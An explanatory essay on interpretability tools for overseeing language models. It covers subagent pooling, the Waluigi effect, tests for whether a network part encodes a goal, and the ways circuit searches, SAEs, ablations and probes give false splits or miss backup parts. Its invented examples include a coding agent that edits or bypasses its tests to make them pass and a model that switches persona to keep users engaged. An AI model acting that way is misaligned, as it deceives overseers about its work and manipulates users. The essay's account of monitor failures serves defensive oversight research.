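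With a third outcome, both subagents can gain. Suppose they assign (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and (0.90, 0.02, 0.08), agreeing on the best outcome but disagreeing about the other two. The square root of 0.08 × 0.02 is 0.04, which is less than the average of 0.05, so logarithmic pooling moves probability from the disputed outcomes to the shared favourite. The pool is about (0.918, 0.041, 0.041), and each subagent's score rises from −0.375 to −0.360. Averaging the distributions would lower both scores to −0.417. Lee and colleagues prove that with at least three outcomes, logarithmic pooling can benefit every member of some groups, but that averaging can never benefit one member without harming another.

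The paper also proves that for some groups, no choice of weights lets every member gain, and that a subagent that gains from a coalition may consist of smaller subagents that lose. A coalition that looks stable at one level of description can therefore look unstable at a finer one.

Another theorem concerns the "Waluigi effect", the observation that training a model to be helpful can make an opposite character easier to bring out. If a helpful component gains weight while the model's overall behaviour must stay almost the same, some opposing component may have to gain weight to cancel the change. But developers usually train a model to change its behaviour, and the theorem is less informative when the change can be large.

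### From subagents to physical parts

The mathematics doesn't identify the subagents in a real model. Lee and colleagues show that any distribution in their framework can be split into any number of different subagents. For example, an even chance of A and B could come from pooling two subagents that give A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, or two that give it 0.6 and 0.4. The first two disagree strongly and the second two only slightly, but the model's output is the same. Lee and colleagues also state that their components need not match any circuit or persona.

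A researcher would have to measure what a physical part contributes to link it to a subagent. Pooling adds log-odds, so in the two-outcome example the first subagent contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 9 \approx 1.10$ in favour of A and the second contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 1.5 \approx 0.20$. If the first subagent is a real part of the network, ablating it should leave log-odds of 0.20 and lower the probability of A from 0.79 to 0.55. A very different result would mean the part doesn't have the predicted role, or that later parts have compensated.

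Even a correct prediction wouldn't determine the subagent's beliefs. A contribution of 1.10 could come from a subagent at (0.9, 0.1) with a weight of one half, or from one at about (0.99, 0.01) with a weight of one quarter. The researcher would need to measure the weight independently.

Another problem is that, in a language model, the theory most directly describes the choice of the next token rather than the results of that choice. A part may make "yes" more likely, but "yes" can approve a safety check in one conversation and a cyber attack in another. To have a goal in the ordinary sense, the part would have to promote whichever words lead to the same result in the world.

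### Testing for a goal in one part

A researcher studying the coding agent that edits its tests might find a part that is active just before the edits. Suppose ablating that part lowers the editing rate from 40% of tasks to 5%, but lowers the agent's success rate on ordinary programming tasks only from 70% to 69%. In this invented case, the part affects what the agent chooses much more than what it can do, but it could still be a habit of opening test files rather than an objective.

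Locking the files would help distinguish the two. If the intact agent then alters the program that runs the tests, but rarely does so when the part is ablated, the same part supports two quite different routes to the same result. That is much better evidence for a goal. The evidence would be stronger still if the researcher could replace the outcome that the part represents, for example changing "tests pass" to "program runs faster", and the agent then took suitable steps towards the new outcome.

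| Test | Result that suggests a goal | What current tools can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Block the usual route | The model finds another route to the same outcome | Behaviour in simulated tasks, without locating the goal |
| Change the cue but not the stakes | The preferred outcome changes with the cue | Choice rates in each context, as in the drift experiments |
| Ablate the suspected part | The choice changes but the relevant skills don't | Effects on short tasks, if other parts don't compensate |
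| Replace the represented outcome | The model plans towards the new outcome | Effects on single answers and planned rhymes in Claude |
| Strengthen rival parts in turn | Each part moves choices towards its own outcome | Effects of steering persona features |

The replacement test is furthest from routine use. The Decoder describes one swap that changed an answer about legs and another that changed the planned ending of a rhyme, and both effects appear within a few words. An agent that edits tests may take hundreds of actions, and a researcher would have to show that the swapped-in outcome guides most of them.

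A router would need a different test, since ablating any one character may leave the rule for choosing characters in place. The researcher could record which persona features are active and look for what predicts the switches between them. If a model switches to whichever character keeps the user talking, even when users respond to very different characters, engagement explains the switches better than any one character's goals do.

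Long tasks also need many repetitions, because variance grows with the number of actions. A researcher needs about 80 complete runs with the part and 80 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the editing rate from 40% to 20%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 40% to 35% takes nearly 1,500 runs of each kind.

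## Telling real specialisation from a monitoring failure

Testing a part for a goal only makes sense if the part exists and the overseer is still tracking the right thing. The tools can fail in three ways. In a false split, the tool reports one computation as two parts. A missed part exists in the model, but the tool doesn't find it. A lost part is one that the overseer used to track but that the monitor no longer reads. Each failure can look just like a real fact about the model:

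| Failure | What the overseer sees | What would look the same |
|---|---|---|
| False split | Two circuits or features with little overlap | Two separate parts |
| Missed part | No candidate, or an ablation that changes almost nothing | A model without the skill, or one that uses shared machinery for it |
| Lost part | A monitor whose scores no longer match the labels | An update that removed the function or moved it to other parts |

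Several tests can tell these apart, and it makes sense to start with the cheapest.

### Retrain the probe, then repeat the search

The easiest test is to retrain the probe. If the part still works and only its direction has changed, the new probe should do about as well as the old one did before the update. If the information is gone, the new probe should do about as badly as the old one does after the update.

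A good score doesn't prove that the old part survived, because the new probe may have learned from something else, such as the prompts' vocabulary. To check, the developer can train another probe on the vectors that enter the model's first layer. If that probe has an AUC of 0.92, an AUC of 0.94 deeper in the model is only weak evidence that the old part survived.

The next test is to repeat the search with new data, a new random seed and a different method. A real part should turn up again, though perhaps in a different form. If the overseer compares only which units the searches selected, it may mistake one mechanism for several.

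Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) produced a false split of this kind in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They gave five Pythia models a copying task. Each sequence contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, and the model has to continue with the target word. They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a mixed condition. They ran an automated circuit search three times per model for each condition, which produced 75 circuits.

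The circuits looked specialised. In every model, circuits from the same word-frequency band shared slightly more connections than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were right on 92% of sequences of common words, but circuits found with common words were right on only 72% of sequences of rarer words. From these results, an overseer could easily have concluded that the model has extra machinery for rare words.

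To test this, Makou and colleagues started with the connections that all five conditions shared and added those found in only one. If the added connections were specialised, they should have helped mainly with the condition they came from. But the average gain in the other conditions was 81% to 97% as large, depending on the model. The researchers also copied internal activity from one run into another, both within and between bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activity at least 94% of the time, with little difference between the two cases. They call this mismatch phantom specialisation.

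Most of the differences between circuits came from the search itself. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections found for a band appeared in all three searches, yet the three circuits did equally well on each other's test data. The search removes connections one at a time. If either of two connections is enough, a tiny difference in the data may determine which one stays.

An overseer should therefore test each circuit on the other circuit's inputs. If the circuits work equally well on both sets of inputs, the split is probably false. Circuits that are separate should fail to replace each other. The smallest advantage the test could reliably detect was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and the test can't detect specialisation inside a single attention head or MLP.

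Low overlap isn't always harmless, either. Mahale compared how circuits from different search settings function and found that they were not interchangeable, so the overseer has to run the transfer test each time.

### When several explanations fit equally well

Even a perfect search may find more than one right answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many of its subnetworks computed XOR perfectly on their own. A single subnetwork could also have several valid interpretations, and two different algorithms passed every intervention test.

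Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict or control the network. That is reasonable for an alarm, which only needs one reliable signal. It is riskier for removal, because a developer who deletes one circuit sufficient to produce a behaviour may leave another running.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for similar redundancy in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from Simba to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer (Simba in the example) in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never did.

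Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened more often when the model was less confident, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

These subsets may not be separate mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the model's preference for the right answer by 1. If the preference starts at 3.5, any four neurons can reverse it, so the group contains three non-overlapping sets that can each do so. If it starts at 7.5, reversing it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must overlap. The neurons' effects in the experiment roughly added up, so simple addition could explain both the alternative subsets and the link with confidence.

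### Controls with nothing to find

The random-network control checks whether a tool finds convincing parts even in a network that has learned nothing. If the parts come from training, they should disappear when researchers randomise the weights.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, keeping the weights' mean and variance the same. They trained SAEs on the resulting activations, had a language model label 100 features sampled from each SAE, and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing. In many settings, the scores were close to those for the trained models, especially at larger sizes. Scores fell to about chance only in a control where every token got a new random vector each time it appeared.

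The input text probably explains much of this. Even in a random network, a given word always starts from the same vector, and later layers carry some of that pattern forward. One feature in an untrained model responded to the word "papers" and received an accurate label, but the feature reflected the input and not anything the model had learned.

Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, and this did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained models but stayed lower in the random ones. Features for broader ideas, such as economic development, therefore seem to depend on training. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average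 label score doesn't show that SAEs have succeeded, not that SAEs fail on trained models.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and randomised parts of the SAEs instead. Some SAEs had fixed random feature directions, some had a fixed random encoder, and others had feature directions that could move only a limited distance from a random start. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for label accuracy, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

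The comparison is less damaging to SAEs than it sounds. On reconstruction, labels and editing, the version that came closest to ordinary SAEs was the one whose directions could turn by up to 37 degrees. A random starting direction is almost at right angles to any useful direction, and a turn of 37 degrees can raise the cosine similarity between them to about 0.6, so these SAEs could still learn a lot about directions. With completely fixed directions, one type of SAE explained 58% of the variance instead of 85%, and another scored about 0.6 on editing instead of 0.73. But fixed random directions still matched ordinary SAEs at detecting concepts in some settings, so success on that test is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs.

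Another control is to run the tool on a model that lacks the skill, as Han and colleagues did with GPT-2. For attack code, the developer could use an early checkpoint or a model whose training data excluded the subject. If the tool finds the same "attack-writing part" in such a model, it is probably responding to the topic.

### Ablation in both directions

If two parts are separate, ablating each one should harm its own job but not the other's, a pattern called double dissociation. If the tool has split one computation in two, ablating either half should harm both jobs. The result also depends on what the researcher replaces the original activity with.

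In another experiment, Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B to choose the right capital city from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect, so the selected group passed the usual control. But replacing the group's activations with those from other questions changed almost nothing. Their typical activation was 2.53 and differed from their average by only about 0.12. The model relied on this nearly constant signal, but there was no sign that it carried information about any particular capital.

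Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put different replacements on one scale. Suppose a neuron's activation is $a$ on a true statement and $a'$ on a matching false one, with midpoint $m$. Replacing the activation with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(v-m)}{a-a'}$$

The dose is 1 in a normal run, 0 when the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it carries the opposite signal. If the neuron's activation is normally 5 for a true input and 3 for a false one, setting it to 4 gives a dose of 0. Setting it to zero (zero ablation) on the true input gives −4, which is four times the normal strength of the opposite signal. Any damage may then come from an activation that never normally occurs in the model. Replacing activations with values from normal runs is safer, and a part that matters only under zero ablation needs more testing.

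### How self-repair hides a part

Ablation can also understate a component's role. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another layer's effect increased and partly compensated for the loss. Other researchers have found this self-repair in several models.

Suppose a main part supplies 3 units of a skill, and a backup makes up any shortfall, up to 3 units. Ablating either part alone changes nothing, because the remaining part can supply all 3 units. Only ablating both removes the skill, so an overseer who tested one part at a time would report that neither matters.

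*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case close to this in GPT-2 small, where three attention heads do much of the computation for the name-completion task that Mahale used. The model's preference for the right name is normally 2.57, but ablating all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

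Gong and colleagues find backups by measuring each head's ablation effect twice, once with the main heads working and once without them. They rank heads by

$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}(u \mid \text{main heads removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid \text{main heads intact})$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output when head $u$ is ablated. This identified the known backups with an AUC of 0.941, while the best comparison method that used only the intact model reached 0.665. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUC fell to 0.40. The method had therefore found backups for the main heads in particular. Holding the selected heads at their normal output, so that they couldn't compensate, made the loss of the main heads much more damaging.

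Gong and colleagues also prove that measuring components individually in the intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. However, their method needs a main part to remove. An overseer who hasn't found one could start with the highest-ranked candidates, even if ablating them has little effect.

Self-repair usually doesn't hide the effect of an ablation completely. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured individual attention heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens and found that self-repair was common in later layers but incomplete. Ablating a repaired head still had a small, noticeable effect, which an overseer shouldn't treat as zero.

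Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups switch on. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, where one or two neurons carried over half of the effect. They varied the dose in these neurons and measured how much each later component contributed to the right answer:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

If $\gamma$ is negative, the component is a counterweight that opposes the main signal in normal runs. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, which looks like compensation. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test on the task of supplying a name followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

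A backup can follow this rule and still look dormant. If own is 1 and $\gamma$ is −1, the component contributes 0 when the signal is at its normal dose and 1 when the signal is gone. Its contribution rises smoothly as the signal weakens, so an overseer could look for backups by weakening a part slightly instead of deleting it. But the researchers chose the 81 components because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, and three of the ten heads did not follow the rule, so other kinds of backup may exist.

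Self-repair can also make functions look more separate than they are. Suppose functions A and B share a part, but only B has a backup for it. Ablating the shared part harms A but not B, which looks like half of a double dissociation. Repeating the ablation with the backup disabled would show that both functions depend on the part.

### What the parts leave unexplained

The overseer can run the model with only the parts it has found and check which behaviour is missing. Some loss is normal, as the weight-splitting results showed, so the overseer should compare the loss on texts that use the skill with the loss on other texts. If the known parts reproduce 95% of the model's answers on ordinary code but only 60% on attack code, the tool has probably missed something specific to attack code. A similar loss on both would suggest that the tool is imprecise in general, although a missed part used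 for both could also cause it.

This test works only if everything outside the known parts is turned off. Many evaluations keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. Makou and colleagues compared this with keeping only the selected connections. In their largest model, keeping all the outgoing connections raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by about 85 percentage points. An overseer who did this could conclude that almost nothing was missing.

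### Testing the tool on planted parts

The most expensive test is to build a model with known parts and check whether the tool finds them and keeps them separate, as it should if it can detect real specialisation. If the tool misses the known parts, its failure to find a part in the model being monitored is weak evidence that no such part exists.

Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers to follow two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to copy a token from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, direct ablations confirmed that copying relied on the attention heads in the later layers and that recalling answers from the table relied on the MLPs in those layers.

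The circuit search distinguished the rules in all six cases. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, compared with 0.21 for different rules, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. This makes it less likely that the searches with common and rare words missed a large difference. But a division between attention heads and MLPs is much easier to detect than one between attack code and defensive code. Six is also a small sample, since a tool that detects planted parts only 61% of the time would still find all six about 5% of the time. Models trained with gradient routing could provide harder and more realistic tests.

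Korznikov and colleagues trained four types of SAE on artificial data containing 3,200 known features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space. Some features were much more common than others. All four SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The SAEs mostly found the most common features, so an SAE with good reconstruction may still miss a dangerous skill that the model rarely uses.

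When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the others recovered almost none. But in language models, Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs were less consistent across random seeds than older SAEs with a sparsity penalty. An overseer therefore can't substitute consistency between seeds for a planted-part test. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike many in language, so the exact recovery rates may not apply to real models.

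### A monitor that falls from 0.95 to 0.68

In a hypothetical case, a developer has found 200 neurons that help a model write attack code. Ablating them lowers the model's success rate from 60% to 15% on attack-code tasks and from 80% to 78% on ordinary coding. A probe on the residual stream just after these neurons detects attack code with an AUC of 0.95, which falls to 0.68 after an update.

The developer trains a new probe at the same place. An AUC of 0.94 would be clearly better than the old one's, but 0.70 would not, because with 100 harmful and 100 benign test prompts its 95% range is about 0.63 to 0.77. The developer then measures the updated model's success rate on attack code before and after ablating the same 200 neurons.

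| AUC of new probe | Success rate | Success rate after ablation | Most likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 58% | 14% | Drift: the part still works, but its direction has changed | Use the new probe and reset its threshold |
| 0.94 | 58% | 55% | A new pathway or a backup | Search for the neurons that now matter |
| 0.94 | 12% | 11% | The model recognises attack code but can no longer write it | Try to restore the skill by fine-tuning |
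| 0.70 | 58% | 14% | The part works, but the probe can't read its signal there | Try other layers and a more flexible probe |
| 0.70 | 58% | 55% | A new pathway that the old monitor doesn't cover | Repeat the whole search and add another safeguard meanwhile |
| 0.70 | 12% | 11% | Loss of the function | Try to restore the skill by fine-tuning |

The developer should also repeat the ablation on ordinary coding. If performance there now falls from 80% to 50%, the neurons still matter for attack code but no longer form a separate part. A new probe would fix the alarm, but deleting the neurons would do far more damage than before.

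If ablating the old neurons barely lowers the success rate, they may be idle, or a backup may be compensating for their loss. The developer can look for components whose effects grow when the neurons are removed. Growth would be evidence of a backup, but finding none wouldn't rule one out, because several small components could together compensate.

A low success rate is also ambiguous, since the model may have lost the skill or may refuse to use it. If brief fine-tuning restores the skill much faster than an untrained model could learn it, the update probably hid the skill rather than removing it. Failure to restore the skill is weaker evidence that it is gone, because the developer may have used too little data or the wrong settings.

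A new probe with an AUC of 0.82 would not by itself show whether the signal had weakened, become harder for a linear probe to read, or moved partly to another layer. More labelled prompts and probes at other layers could narrow down the cause, but until they do, the developer should treat the monitor as unreliable.

### The minimum evidence for a report

A developer should have a double dissociation on new data before reporting "a separate subsystem". The selective damage should be clearly greater than for random groups of units of the same size, and it should persist when the replacement activations come from normal runs. Repeating the search with a different seed and new texts should find a part with the same function, even if the units differ. Each part should also fail to do the other's job in a transfer test, and the tool should not find the same division in a random network or a model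 without the skill. Without this evidence, "candidate subsystem" is more accurate.

A report of "none found" needs evidence that the search could have succeeded. It should name the units that the developer searched, because Saha and colleagues found separate functions in networks where a search over neurons found none. The texts used in the search must call for the skill in question. The same tool should have found parts of similar size and rarity that were planted as a test, and the report should give the success rate. The developer should also have removed the leading candidates together, to check for parts that back each other up, and measured how much of the skilled behaviour the known parts fail to reproduce.

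In the invented case, an adequate report might read: "We found no separate attack-writing part among groups of up to 500 neurons. The same search found 18 of 20 planted parts of 200 neurons, and the known parts reproduce 91% of the model's answers on attack code." If the developer hasn't tried the tool on planted parts, they should report the result as "inconclusive" instead of "none found".
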